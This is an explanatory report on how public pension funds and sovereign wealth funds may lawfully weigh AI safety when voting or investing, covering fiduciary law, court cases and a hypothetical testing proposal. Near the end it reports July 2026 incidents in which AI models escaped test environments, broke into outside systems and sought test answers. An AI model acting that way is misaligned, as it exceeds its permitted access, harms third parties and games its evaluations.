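# Fiduciary duties and mandate limits for state investors weighing AI safety

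## State investors and their stakes in AI companies

State investors are public pension funds, public pension reserves and sovereign wealth funds, which invest large pools of money under public law or a government's instructions. They own a good deal of the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), often simply because they invest across the whole stock market and those companies have become a large part of it. Most state investors work under a return mandate, a law or instruction that makes financial return, at an accepted level of risk, the fund's objective. AI safety here means measures by an AI company that lower the chance or size of serious harm to people, including people outside the company. Some of these measures can conflict with a return mandate because they cost money that the company never gets back. A state investor could still give weight to safety when it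 votes its shares, talks to a company's board, buys or sells. Whether the law allows or even requires this depends on whose money the fund holds and why it favours safety.

### Whose money it is

A pension fund invests money to pay the pensions of a specific group of people, called its beneficiaries. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan in Canada has 343,000 beneficiaries, including working members and pensioners, according to Goodwin (2025), a law firm that advised the plan when it bought a stake in the AI developer Anthropic. The people who control the money on the beneficiaries' behalf are called trustees, though some funds use another title. Trustees owe a fiduciary duty, which is the legal duty to act loyally and carefully when managing property for others. Its two main parts are the duty of loyalty, which is to act for the beneficiaries and not for oneself or third parties, and the duty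 of prudence, which is to invest with the care, skill and attention to risk of a competent investor.

A sovereign wealth fund holds money for a state and, in effect, for its future citizens. The largest is Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which, despite its name, has no members and pays no pensions. It invests the country's oil and gas revenue and now covers roughly a quarter of the government's budget, as DW's *Norway wealth fund sounds alarm on AI stock market bubble* (2026) reported. Singapore's GIC manages the country's foreign reserves. Such funds have no named beneficiaries who could complain to a court, so their managers answer chiefly to a mandate, in which the government or parliament sets the fund's aims and what it may own. Public pension reserves fall somewhere between sovereign wealth funds and ordinary pension funds. CPP Investments, for example, invests the money that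 Canada's national pension plan does not yet need for benefits.

Many mandates also name a benchmark, the index of securities against which the owner measures the fund's return, and this can determine most of what the fund owns. Karin Thorburn, a finance professor who served on a Norwegian government panel about Norway's fund, told DW that its managers have "almost no room to deviate from the index". Such a fund cannot easily sell its shares in a large AI company, because if the shares then rise, the fund falls behind its benchmark. It can still practise stewardship, which means using ownership rights, chiefly voting and talks with boards, to influence a company. Exclusion is a harsher tool, a decision to sell a company's shares and not to hold them again.

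### What the funds own

Public pension funds have a lot of AI exposure that no one chose. In 2026 staff at the Los Angeles County Employees Retirement Association, a $94 billion fund, sorted its listed and private holdings by whether each company supplied AI services or infrastructure. They concluded that AI made up between 8% and 19% of the fund. The width of that range suggests that the estimate depends heavily on which companies are counted as AI companies.

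The Los Angeles figures come from Randazzo's *The Many Ways A.I. Will Reshape Pensions*, an article for the Equable Institute, which studies American public pensions. The article also estimates that at least 8% to 10% of US public pension assets, or $500 billion to $600 billion, was invested in about 50 listed AI-related companies in spring 2026. The estimate is based on 13F forms, on which large investors in the United States list their American-traded shares each quarter. The institute took the first-quarter 2026 filings of 23 of the 25 largest public funds and added up the holdings in its basket of 50 companies, which came to 8.6% of the large funds' assets. Those 25 funds hold about two-thirds of all public pension money, so the national figure presumably assumes that smaller funds invest a similar share in these companies.

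Randazzo thinks, with good reason, that the figure is too low. It excludes shares that outside managers hold for the pension funds, as well as private equity and private debt, and it predates this year's big stock market listings. But it also counts all "AI-related" companies, a much broader group than the handful of firms that build the most advanced models. The amount invested in companies whose safety testing a shareholder might hope to change is therefore smaller, and the filings in this form do not show by how much.

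Norway's sovereign wealth fund was worth $2.4 trillion in August 2026, with about 70% in shares and roughly a third of those shares in technology. Its technology stock was therefore worth around $550 billion, close to the estimate for all American public pension funds combined, though that estimate covers AI holdings rather than technology stock. Nicolai Tangen, the fund's chief executive, warned that month of a sharp fall in AI valuations. Javier Capape, a specialist in sovereign funds, told DW that the fund's own stress test of an AI correction showed a loss of about 18% of its value, or some $430 billion. This concern is about price, and whether a company is overvalued is a separate question from whether it is dangerous.

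The International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds, a membership body, found in *Concentration and Convergence* (2026) that technology has stayed at about a quarter of the value of sovereign funds' disclosed direct investments since 2018, while its weight in the S&P 500 index of large American companies has climbed to about half. The forum could not observe the funds' index holdings, which would mirror the market, so its finding is weak evidence about their total holdings.

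Some state investors have invested in Anthropic repeatedly. GIC joined the company's $13 billion funding round in September 2025 and led the next one, $30 billion in February 2026, alongside the investment firm Coatue, according to GIC (2026). In May 2026 it co-led a third round, of $65 billion, which valued the company at $965 billion. Anthropic (2026) listed Temasek, Singapore's other state investor, and MGX of Abu Dhabi among the significant investors in that round. The Qatar Investment Authority took part in all three, Zawya reported. Fortune (2026) also counted funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi among the company's backers. Anthropic's announcement does not give the amount each fund invested, so outsiders cannot tell how large these states' stakes are.

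The Canadian funds have disclosed more. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *CPP investments buys CPP a century of breathing room* reports that CPP Investments put US$50 million into Anthropic, a tiny sum for the country's largest pension fund. The fund put much more, about C$416 million, into xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The same publication's *Canada's largest pension fund faces scrutiny over its stake* described criticism of that investment from governance experts and campaigners after controversies over xAI's chatbot, Grok. The investment appears to be a loan rather than an equity stake, because CPP Investments listed it next to loans and a purchase of drug royalties, ahead of its private equity deals. A lender can write conditions into the loan but has no shares to vote.

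Ontario Teachers' holds shares in Anthropic and in SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, which now owns xAI. It first bought SpaceX shares in 2019 for a reported $220 million. On 30 June 2026 it held 50.7 million shares worth $8.66 billion, as CIO's *SpaceX Fuels Ontario Teachers’ 9.5% H1 Return* (2026) calculated from the plan's filing. That was about 4% of the pension plan's assets, and by late August the shares had lost nearly $2 billion in value. PSP Investments, which invests for Canada's federal public servants, held 100,000 SpaceX shares on 30 June, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *A federal pension giant joins the SpaceX cap table after record debut*. At the price in Ontario's filing, they were worth about $17 million.

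Pension funds also invest in AI developers indirectly, through venture capital funds. As limited partners, they supply capital, while the venture firm decides what to buy and how to cast any votes. Business and Human Rights Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future*, a briefing by campaign groups, traced at least 79 public pension funds to 32 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose generative AI has current or potential military uses. The count covers all 32 companies together, so it does not measure any one fund's stake in OpenAI.

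### Which developers are on the stock market

Shareholders' rights depend heavily on whether a company is listed. According to the campaigners' briefing, investors in private companies cannot use some ordinary tools, such as filing a shareholder proposal, a resolution that an investor puts to a vote of all shareholders. Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have been listed for many years. SpaceX listed on 12 June 2026, which took xAI public too. Anthropic followed on 19 November, selling shares at $83 each and raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) gives its value as $1.5 trillion. OpenAI is still private. It filed confidential listing papers in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork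 for IPO* (2026). In August its finance chief told staff that it was aiming to list in 2027, or sooner if growth stayed strong, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Frier Tells Employees Not To Worry About Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

When AI companies list their shares, state funds that track an index will buy them as the index adds them, whatever the funds' boards think of AI. The new owners also get votes, though not always enough to decide the outcome. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally and is held by a company the founders own. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance stockholders' financial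 interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This requirement applies to the company and does not replace the duty that a pension fund holding its shares owes to the fund's own members.

### A test case

In a hypothetical case, a large AI developer is listed on an American exchange, with one vote per share and no controlling founder. A shareholder files a proposal asking the board to have outsiders test every major model before release. The testing would go beyond what the law requires and would delay each release somewhat, which would reduce sales and may let a rival release first. The board recommends a vote against. The vote is advisory, so the board could ignore even a majority, though doing so would do some damage to its standing with investors.

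A state investor owns 1% of the developer and, because it follows a broad index, about 1% of every other listed company too. It can vote for the proposal or against it, and it can press the board in private. It could also sell, but then it would lose its vote and the models would go out untested all the same. (At Anthropic, with its founders' share, the proposal could win every other vote and still fail.)

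### Three reasons to vote yes

The investor might support the proposal because testing protects the developer's value, because it protects the rest of the portfolio, or because it is right regardless of the return. The invented numbers here illustrate how these reasons can lead to different decisions. In each column, the delay costs the developer $2 billion, but the expected loss that testing prevents varies. This is the size of a possible loss multiplied by the reduction in its probability.

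| | Testing pays for the developer | Testing pays for the portfolio | Testing does not pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of delay to the developer | $2bn | $2bn | $2bn |
| Expected loss prevented at the developer | $3bn | $1bn | $0.5bn |
| Expected loss prevented at other companies | none | $5bn | $1bn |
| Net result for the developer | +$1bn | −$1bn | −$1.5bn |
| Net result for the state investor's 1% of everything | +$10m | +$40m | −$5m |

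In the first column, even a shareholder who owned nothing else should want the tests. A model that does serious damage can bring lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, and outside testers may catch the fault first. The campaigners' briefing reports that uninstalls of ChatGPT in the United States rose by 295% after OpenAI's defence partnership, though those customers left over military work, not a safety failure. That percentage is weak evidence of lasting harm to the company's value without the starting number or the effect on revenue.

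The second column depends on an externality, a cost or benefit to others from a company's conduct that does not appear in the company's own accounts. Testing loses the developer money, so its board has a sound commercial reason to resist. The state investor still gains overall because it also owns the banks, hospitals and utilities that a faulty model might have damaged. It would therefore vote for testing, while an investor with all its money in the developer would vote against it.

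By the third column, there is no financial return left. The tests might still prevent injuries or deaths without affecting any share price, and a trustee might think that reason enough to pay for them. Five million dollars is trivial to a fund of this size, but its beneficiaries bear that loss for the good of others.

The first two reasons rest on financial factors, which are considerations expected to affect the fund's risk or return. Some American statutes call these "pecuniary factors". The third rests on a non-financial factor, which the investor weighs for its own sake. The first reason is the easiest to justify legally, the third is the hardest, and the second is open to dispute. In some places, therefore, two trustees could cast the same vote on the proposal for different reasons, and only one of them would be acting lawfully.

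Advocates tend not to separate these reasons. The Business and Human Rights Centre briefing cites litigation risk at AI companies, the stable economy that a widely invested pension fund depends on, and the values of teachers and nurses who do not want their savings to fund harm, and it concludes that fiduciary duty and responsible investment do not conflict. That conclusion holds in the first column of the table, and perhaps in the second, but not in the third. In practice nobody knows which column a real proposal belongs in, because a fund's staff can only estimate the expected losses. A trustee who wants the tests on moral grounds can probably find a defensible estimate that makes them financially worthwhile.

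## Whose interests a public pension fund must serve

Under American pension law, a trustee who votes for safety testing partly because it will save lives may be breaching their duty, even if they also have a sound estimate that the testing will benefit the fund financially. Each state sets its own rules for public funds. California's are a good example because voters put them into the state constitution in unusual detail.

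### Loyalty and prudence in California

Article XVI, section 17 of the California Constitution gives the board of a public pension system full authority over its investments, subject to duties of loyalty and prudence. Loyalty requires board members to act "solely in the interest of" the plan's members and their beneficiaries. They may act only to provide benefits, keep employers' contributions low and cover the reasonable costs of running the plan. Their duty to the plan's members "shall take precedence over any other duty".

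Prudence means using the care, skill and diligence that a prudent person familiar with the field would use to run a similar enterprise with similar aims. Board members must also diversify investments to minimize the risk of loss and maximize returns, unless diversifying would clearly be imprudent.

The employers are public bodies such as cities and school districts, so keeping their contributions low saves taxpayers money. Section 17 therefore protects taxpayers, though it ranks them behind the members. It gives weight to the wider public interest in only one provision, which allows the legislature to prohibit certain investments in the public interest if the ban is compatible with the board's duties of care and loyalty. It gives no such power to a trustee who considers an AI company dangerous to the public.

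Voters adopted this wording in 1992 through Proposition 162. The measure declared that trustees "must be free from political meddling and intimidation", as quoted in a California court opinion. Separate statutes repeat the duties in similar words for California's two big funds. *Government Code section 20151* covers the public employees' fund, CalPERS, and *Education Code section 22250* covers the teachers' fund, CalSTRS.

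The duties come from the law of trusts, which governs people who hold property for someone else's benefit. The *Restatement (Second) of Trusts*, a widely used summary of that law, requires a trustee "not to be guided by the interest of any third person", in a passage quoted on the legal website JD Supra. The legal scholars John Langbein and Richard Posner concluded in 1980 that this duty forbade social investing (choosing investments for social reasons) as funds then practised it.

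### The influence of federal pension law

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), a federal statute, governs private employers' pension plans. It does not cover state and local plans, but some states model their own pension laws on it, as the law firm Morgan Lewis' *State Anti-ESG Bills May Complicate Public Retirement Plan Investing* (2022) explains. Like California's law, ERISA requires a plan's managers to act "solely in the interest of the participants and beneficiaries", for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits and paying reasonable expenses, according to an article from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal association. California's main addition was the goal of keeping employers' contributions low.

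*The Singular Role of Public Pension Funds in Corporate Governance* (Fisch and Schwartz, 2026) calls ERISA's exclusive benefit rule the "de facto legal standard" for public funds. It cites a survey by David Webber, which found that the vast majority of states either copy the rule or use very similar language. A public fund's federal tax status also depends on following the tax authority's version of the rule. When a state statute uses ERISA's words, state judges will naturally look at how federal courts have read them, though those readings do not bind them.

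Before the 1950s, state legislatures listed the securities a public pension fund could buy, typically federal bonds and those of the state and its local governments, which left managers little to decide. Funds came under trust law's prudence standard when they moved into shares, and rules structured like ERISA's followed after 1974. Fisch and Schwartz argue that the exclusive benefit rule was originally meant to prevent looting and self-dealing by managers, not public-minded investing. They may be right about the history, but the Supreme Court has since read ERISA's text as imposing a duty to pursue financial benefits. Fiduciary duties also cover shareholder votes. In 1988 the Labor Department, which oversees ERISA, told private pension managers that deciding how to vote shares is a fiduciary act.

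### When a trustee has mixed motives

A court can judge a trustee's loyalty by motive or by result. Under a sole interest rule, trustees may act only for the beneficiaries, and a trustee who also wants to help someone else breaks the rule even if the beneficiaries lose nothing. Under a best interest rule, loyalty depends on the outcome for the beneficiaries, so a mixed motive is not in itself a breach. The case for the stricter rule is that people easily persuade themselves that what they want is also profitable. The Federalist Society article defends it on this ground, arguing that mixed motives lead to poor judgement and then to financial loss.

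In *Reconciling Fiduciary Duty and Social Conscience* (2020), Schanzenbach and Sitkoff apply the sole interest rule to ESG investing, the use of environmental, social and governance information in investment decisions. They distinguish "collateral benefits" investing, which aims to help third parties or satisfy the trustee's own ethics, from "risk-return" investing, which aims to improve the fund's return for the risk it takes. They conclude that American trust law permits ESG investing only if the trustee reasonably believes it will improve the beneficiary's risk-adjusted return and has no other motive.

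Their article drew on consulting work for an investment manager, now called Federated Hermes, which had an interest in knowing what its clients could lawfully buy. In a letter to the US securities regulator, Federated Hermes (2020) listed voting and talks with management as forms of risk-return investing. A vote for safety testing would fit that description if the trustee cast it for the sake of the fund's return.

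The two rules give different answers in the test case of the AI developer and the testing proposal:

| Why the trustee votes for testing | Effect on the fund | Sole interest rule | Best interest rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To raise the return | Gain | Lawful | Lawful |
| To raise the return and save lives | Gain | Breach | Lawful |
| To save lives | Loss | Breach | Breach |

Schanzenbach and Sitkoff also reject the claim that prudence requires trustees to use ESG factors. On their account, a trustee may support testing for the sake of return, but no general duty to consider ESG factors requires this. In a summary for financial planners, Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2020) add that the trustee needs a reasoned, documented analysis and must update it periodically.

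Fisch and Schwartz think the inquiry into trustees' motives has no real substance, because nobody can observe those motives, almost any decision has some defensible link to value, and studies disagree about whether ESG investing raises or lowers returns. When CalPERS sold its tobacco shares in 2001, for instance, it gave the industry's poor financial prospects as the reason. They have a point that motives are hard to prove. In practice, the sole interest rule probably governs the reasons trustees record more than the motives they hold, and a board that records only humanitarian reasons in its minutes gives its opponents evidence that it broke the rule.

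Courts have not always been as strict as Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, who hold that a trustee would breach the duty of loyalty by selling all South African investments out of concern for the victims of apartheid. Baltimore ordered its pension funds to sell their shares in companies doing business in South Africa, and the trustees sued. Maryland's highest court upheld the order in 1989, as Fisch and Schwartz recount. The judges found that the trustees could still build "an almost perfectly diversified portfolio" and that the cost was negligible compared with the funds' total assets. They accepted that the city had acted partly because the old investments offended many fund members and residents.

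That reasoning is close to a best interest rule, because it depends mostly on the cost being small. The $5 million loss in the test case would be negligible by the same measure. But in Baltimore the elected city government had the moral motive, and the trustees were carrying out its law. The case therefore gives much weaker support to trustees who make a moral decision on their own.

### Who bears the loss

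Most public pension funds run defined-benefit plans, in which the employer promises a pension set by a formula, usually based on salary and years of service. The pension does not rise or fall with the fund's investments. Any surplus belongs to the government, which can cover a shortfall by putting in more tax money or demanding larger contributions from current employees. In such a plan, most of that $5 million would come from taxpayers, not from pensioners.

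Members still carry some risk. Poor returns can lead to higher employee contributions or smaller cost-of-living increases, and some plans tie those increases to investment performance. Outright benefit cuts are rare. Fisch and Schwartz report that in Detroit's bankruptcy, the largest by any American city, pensioners received 95% or more of what the city had promised.

Taxpayers' exposure is much larger. Investment returns provide 60% to 65% of public pension funding, and estimates of the national shortfall run from $1 trillion to $4 trillion. In 2023 Tennessee had 105% of the assets it needed to cover its pension promises and Illinois had 51%, so a bad investment decision would hurt an Illinois taxpayer far more than a Tennessee one.

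### The argument that the fund is its own principal

Fisch and Schwartz argue that a public pension fund is a principal, a party with interests of its own, and that its managers are agents of the fund, not of its members. They think the usual view of managers' fiduciary duties, which they call beneficiary primacy, misunderstands what a public fund is.

The argument starts from the fact that a public pensioner has a contract for a set amount. Investors in a mutual fund, by contrast, gain or lose by the manager's decisions, so they need the manager to owe them a duty. Many legal economists think fiduciary duties fill gaps in contracts that cannot spell out good performance, and a contract that specifies the payment leaves no such gap.

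A public pension contract is safe because the government can raise taxes to cover it, which is partly why Congress left public plans out of ERISA. Fisch and Schwartz confine their argument to public plans partly because a private company can go bankrupt and leave its pension plan short of money.

Members also never chose how the fund should invest. A saver can pick a mutual fund that suits her aims and values, but a teacher's pension plan comes with the job. Fisch and Schwartz therefore reason that members have given no instructions for a fiduciary duty to enforce.

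The argument also rests on politics, because legislators and elected officials are the key decision-makers at public funds. Some states order their funds to invest in local projects, and some require ESG investing while others forbid it. These orders would be out of place if a fund existed only to earn money for its members. The political system also guides managers on which values to apply, through statutes, investment policies and the make-up of the board. Voters who disagree with the results can remove the officials responsible.

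If all this is right, managers may weigh the fund's return against the other interests of the public that backs it. They would still owe the fund care and loyalty, so they could not enrich themselves, reward friends or neglect diversification. Within those limits, courts would defer to them much as they defer to company directors. A board could vote for safety testing because the people of its state value the lives at stake, and could give that as its reason.

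Fisch and Schwartz admit that their model conflicts with existing state constitutions, statutes and court decisions, which they want states to change, so a Californian trustee cannot rely on the model today. The model does not specifically favour safety, because a state could also order its funds to ignore the social effects of AI. Managers could not refuse on the ground that the order would reduce returns.

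The argument is weakest where it moves from fixed pensions to public values. If members do not bear the losses, taxpayers do, and few of them chose the fund's investments either. That could be a reason to manage the money for taxpayers' financial benefit, which California's clause on employers' contributions already protects, rather than to spend it on other goals. Paul Rose, another law professor, argues that trustees should owe their duty to the public, including future residents. Fisch and Schwartz object that a duty to so many people leaves a manager without guidance on how to weigh one group's interests against another's. Their own model has much the same problem, because a manager has to infer the fund's goals from statutes, policies and election results that may conflict.

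The law professor Roberta Romano argued in 1993 that politicians use pension money for local projects to hide the cost from voters. She also found that funds earned higher returns when members elected more of the trustees and political appointees held fewer seats. Aleksandar Andonov and two co-authors reported in 2018 that funds with state officials on their boards performed worse. These correlations don't show why returns were lower. Fisch and Schwartz interpret such findings as the natural result of giving up some financial value to pursue other values, which is too generous because favouritism or poor skill could equally explain them. Prosecutors have also won corruption convictions against former heads of both CalPERS and New York State's pension fund.

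Political accountability also depends on people paying attention. About 4% of the roughly 400,000 eligible local government members voted in one CalPERS board election. Fisch and Schwartz concede some truth in this criticism, but they point to Priya Mathur, a CalPERS board president who lost her seat over concerns that she put ESG issues ahead of returns. Her defeat is evidence that members will punish a board for neglecting returns, but it offers little evidence that anyone would hold a fund accountable for its public values on something as technical as testing AI models.

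The existing rule also has a democratic justification, since the public's representatives enacted it. Fisch and Schwartz suspect that lawmakers in many places adopted beneficiary primacy without thinking about it, because they knew of no alternative. California fits that account poorly, because its voters approved the rule directly, in a measure meant to keep politicians away from pension money.

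### The rescue of New York City

In November 1975 New York City was weeks from default. Five city pension funds agreed to buy $2.53 billion of its bonds over about two and a half years, under a rescue plan that also depended on $2.3 billion in federal assistance, according to a document at the Ford Library Museum. The Teachers' Retirement System committed $860 million. Retired teachers sued its trustees for using pension money to rescue the city.

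By ordinary standards, the bonds were a bad investment. They had a speculative rating and almost no market, and the purchases would raise city-related securities from about 17% of the system's assets to a projected 37%. The teachers' side knew the risk. According to Financial History (2019), it had at first refused to buy another issue of rescue bonds during the same crisis, citing fiduciary responsibility, and the trustee Reuben Mitchell warned against putting "all our eggs" in one basket.

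But the retirement system depended on the city, which supplied 62% of its income and guaranteed its pensions. The system's assets covered only 40% of what it owed. Its actuary calculated that without the city's contributions it would use up its reserves in eight to ten years, and city officials expected a default on or soon after 11 December. The trustees still voted against the purchase at first, then negotiated their share down from $1 billion and made it conditional on federal loans to the city. The final $860 million was about what the city would pay into the system over the same period, so the trustees reasoned that the system could be no worse off than if the city went bankrupt.

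In *Withers v. Teachers' Retirement System*, the federal trial judge ruled for the trustees (Conner, 1978). The judge wrote that so large a purchase would have been imprudent without the threat of bankruptcy, but that under that threat it was the way to preserve the fund. On loyalty, the judge found that neither teachers' jobs nor the general public welfare had motivated the trustees, who had considered the city "solely in its capacity as the major and indispensable contributor" to the system.

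This finding distinguished the case from *Blankenship v. Boyle*, a 1971 decision about the United Mine Workers' pension fund. The trustees had bought shares in electricity companies and passed the voting rights to the union, which wanted the companies to burn coal mined by its members. The fund's income rose with the tonnage of that coal, so its beneficiaries stood to gain. The court still found a breach, because the trustees had bought the shares "primarily for the collateral benefits they gave the Union". Of these cases, *Blankenship* bears most directly on a shareholder vote for AI safety. Trustees whose financial reason for such a vote is real but secondary could also be found in breach.

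The Second Circuit affirmed the ruling in *Withers v. Teachers' Retirement System of City of New York* (1979). Fisch and Schwartz count *Withers* among several cases in which judges found a way to approve a public-spirited investment with only a tenuous link to economic value. The actuary's figures make that hard to accept, since the economic value at stake was the fund's survival.

Conner found that the trustees had a single, proper motive, so the ruling does not settle what happens when trustees want to protect both the fund and the public. It also leaves open how serious and how near a threat to the government's finances must be to justify acting on it. An AI disaster that wrecked a state's tax base would threaten its pension fund too, so trustees could in principle make the same argument. However, the New York trustees had a likely default date and an actuary's calculation, and Conner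 limited the decision to "unique circumstances".

In a related case, New York's highest court struck down the legislature's order that the State Comptroller buy $125 million of rescue bonds. The Comptroller is an elected official and the trustee of the state's own pension funds. In *Sgaglione v Levitt*, Chief Judge Breitel (1975) relied on a clause of the state constitution that protects public pensions from being "diminished or impaired". Breitel wrote that the reserve funds existed to protect both pensioners and future taxpayers, and that the trustee's independent judgement was part of that protection. It made no difference that the bonds would take up only 1.6% of the funds.

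New York's legislature kept its power to widen or narrow the kinds of investment the Comptroller may make. On that reasoning, the state could bar its funds from owning certain AI companies but could not order them to invest a fixed amount in a "safe" one. Breitel did not consider a law that told a trustee how to vote a fund's shares. The rule may differ in other states. In 1998 West Virginia's highest court upheld a law directing the state's pension board to put $150 million into bonds for jails, because state law let the legislature set investment guidelines.

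### The challenge to fossil fuel divestment

The more recent New York case began after three of the city's pension funds decided to sell their shares in companies that own fossil fuel reserves. The funds had more than 630,000 current and future beneficiaries, according to the NYC Comptroller's *NYC Pension Funds Lawsuit Challenging Fossil Fuel Divestment* (2023). Four public employees and an advocacy group sued in May 2023, claiming that the trustees had breached their fiduciary duties and worsened the funds' shortfall. PLANSPONSOR's *Lawsuit Against NYC Pension Funds' Divestment in Fossil Fuels Dismissed* reported that a trial judge dismissed the case in July 2024 because the plaintiffs had shown no injury and so lacked standing, the right to bring a claim.

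The Appellate Division, First Department, unanimously agreed in *Wong v New York City Empls.' Retirement Sys* (2025), because the plaintiffs would receive the same pension however well or badly the trustees invested. The judges drew on *Thole v. U.S. Bank*, a 2020 decision in which the US Supreme Court stopped members of a private defined-benefit plan from suing for the same reason. They also found no support for the claim that the funds might fail to pay pensions or that the city could not cover a shortfall. In October 2025, the state's highest court refused to hear a further appeal, according to the Climate Litigation Database's entry for *Wong v. New York City Employees' Retirement System*.

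Brad Lander, then the city's comptroller, called the refusal "a clear and decisive victory" and described climate change as a clear financial risk (NYC Comptroller, 2025). The funds won, but no court decided whether the sale was loyal or prudent, examined the trustees' motives, or tested the claim about financial risk. A fund that votes for AI safety therefore cannot cite the case as approval of its reasons.

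The appeals court, citing Breitel's opinion, also wrote that neither the legislature nor the courts can encroach on the discretion of "politically accountable trustees". But Breitel had expressly left the legislature free to restrict classes of investment, so the court's statement is too broad if meant literally. Fisch and Schwartz, who discuss the trial judge's earlier ruling, see support for their theory in this treatment of pensions as contracts.

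In the test case, a New York City employee who objected to a vote for safety testing would probably lack standing to sue, as would an employee who thought the fund was recklessly ignoring AI risk. A credible threat to the payment of pensions might change that, because the judges stressed that the plaintiffs had no evidence of one. Trustees, fund boards and state attorneys general may still be able to enforce fiduciary duties where members cannot.

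Members have had more success in Oklahoma. A retired state employee challenged a law that let the state treasurer blacklist financial firms for shunning the oil and gas industry, arguing that it would cost the pension system at least $10 million. In 2024 a trial judge blocked the law, partly because it diverted pension money that must be used for the exclusive benefit of pensioners. The state's attorney general appealed.

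## When AI safety counts as a financial factor

American trustees are on the safest legal ground when they back a safety measure because they expect it to raise the fund's return or lower its risk. Safety counts as a financial factor only if poor safety could cost the fund money and the likely cost is material, meaning large enough to matter to an investor. It is easy to describe how poor safety at an AI developer could cost a fund money, but much harder to estimate how much.

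### How poor safety can cost a developer money

In the test case, outside testing costs the developer $2 billion in delayed sales. Suppose the developer is worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its listing, and testing lowers the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. Testing then pays for itself if the accident would take $200 billion, or about 13%, off the developer's value. Large technology companies have lost that much after one disappointing quarter, so the accident would not have to be extreme. But nobody knows how much outside testing lowers the chance of an accident. If the true figure is a tenth of a percentage point, the accident would have to cost $2 trillion for testing to pay for itself, which is more than the company is worth.

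Legal liability is one possible cause of such a loss. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, a chatbot company, agreed to settle lawsuits from families who blamed Character.AI's chatbots for harm to their teenage children, including suicides. The companies did not publish the terms, but almost any sum would be small next to Google's profits. A developer also cannot pay out more than it has, so beyond some point extra harm to victims adds nothing to the shareholders' loss.

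Governments can force a product off the market. In January, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked xAI's Grok after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. These short bans probably cost xAI little, but a ban in the United States would cost it much more. Regulators can also fine a company or impose new rules on it. The European Commission opened an investigation into Grok's images the same month under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

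Lost customers and staff are harder to connect to safety. The jump in ChatGPT uninstalls, for instance, followed a defence deal rather than an accident. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,300 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading developers signed a petition urging the US government to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. They were not resigning, but a developer that depends on a few sought-after researchers has reason to take their concerns seriously.

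Angelo Calvello, a consultant and police pension trustee, mentions the petition in an article for the trade magazine Institutional Investor. He also describes two safety failures from July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity test, two OpenAI models escaped a restricted environment and used an unpatched flaw to reach the open internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test answers. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during similar tests, because a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Two of the organizations did not know about the access until Anthropic told them.

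Break-ins like these could lead to damages claims, though Calvello mentions none. But they do not clearly support the proposal in the test case, because the models got out during testing. More testing would not obviously have stopped them, and badly contained tests could add to the danger. A proposal about how developers contain their models during tests would fit the July failures better.

### Thin evidence on returns

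There is very little direct evidence that safer AI developers earn more for their shareholders, and it is hard to see how there could be much yet. A comparison of careful and careless developers would cover only a handful of companies, with at most a few months of share prices for SpaceX and Anthropic. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have long price histories, but they built most of their value on advertising and software.

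The nearest substitute is research on ESG funds. *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries* (Almazora, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley analysis in which sustainable funds returned a median 4.9% in the first half of 2026, against 4% for traditional funds. *Proposed Labor Department ERISA Rule Puts Politics Ahead of Workers’ Retirement Security* (2026), a press release from the shareholder advocacy group As You Sow, cites a University of Waterloo study of the retirement plans at 12 technology companies, which found that portfolios without fossil fuel holdings returned 8.9% more over ten years. Neither figure is evidence about testing AI models. Six months is also too short to prove much, and the Waterloo result mostly reflects how oil and gas shares did in one decade.

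The market's reaction to the July failures doesn't settle the matter either. Four months after Anthropic's disclosure, investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion. They may have judged the break-ins minor or overlooked a real risk. Calvello takes the second view and calls frontier AI risk "unpriced". He could be right, but a share price can't show whether investors ignored a risk or correctly judged it to be small.

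Safety can count as a financial factor even when the evidence is thin. Trustees need a reasonable expectation, not a published study, and investors often buy shares on hunches about new managers or products. But thin evidence makes any precise figure for the benefit of testing suspect.

### Overpriced shares are a separate problem

Trustees who talk about "AI risk" often mean that AI shares cost too much or that the fund owns too many of them. Nicolai Tangen's warning about Norway's fund concerned price, and the Los Angeles County staff were measuring concentration. Both are ordinary investment risks that trustees can act on without any theory about the dangers of AI, and the duty to diversify already requires them to consider concentration.

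The remedies also differ. A fund that thinks AI shares are overpriced can hold fewer of them, as far as its benchmark allows. Outside testing would not fix the overpricing, and a developer with excellent safety practices can still be a bad investment if its shares cost too much.

Concentration increases a fund's loss from an accident. If a developer lost 13% of its value after an accident, a fund with 1% of its assets in the company would lose 0.13% of its money, and a fund with 5% would lose 0.65%. A board that cites "AI risk" as its reason for a decision should therefore record which risk it means.

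### Whether trustees must look into safety

Calvello argues that trustees must ask about AI safety and that failing to do so "may constitute a breach" of fiduciary duty. He compares safety with other risks that investors cannot see directly. Before lending through a credit manager, a pension fund demands audited accounts and covenants that protect the lender. It also examines a computer-driven fund's stress tests and its means of stopping the program. He says few funds make any equivalent check on a company's advanced AI.

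He proposes that trustees ask the private equity firms that invest their money what controls a company has and who outside the company can verify them. Trustees would also ask how quickly the fund would learn of a failure, who would be accountable, and what the fund could lose if the AI harmed someone else. Another question is whether anyone has the authority to halt deployment, and whether that person has ever used it. A fund has the most leverage to get answers before it commits its money, because afterwards it depends on what the private equity firm chooses to share.

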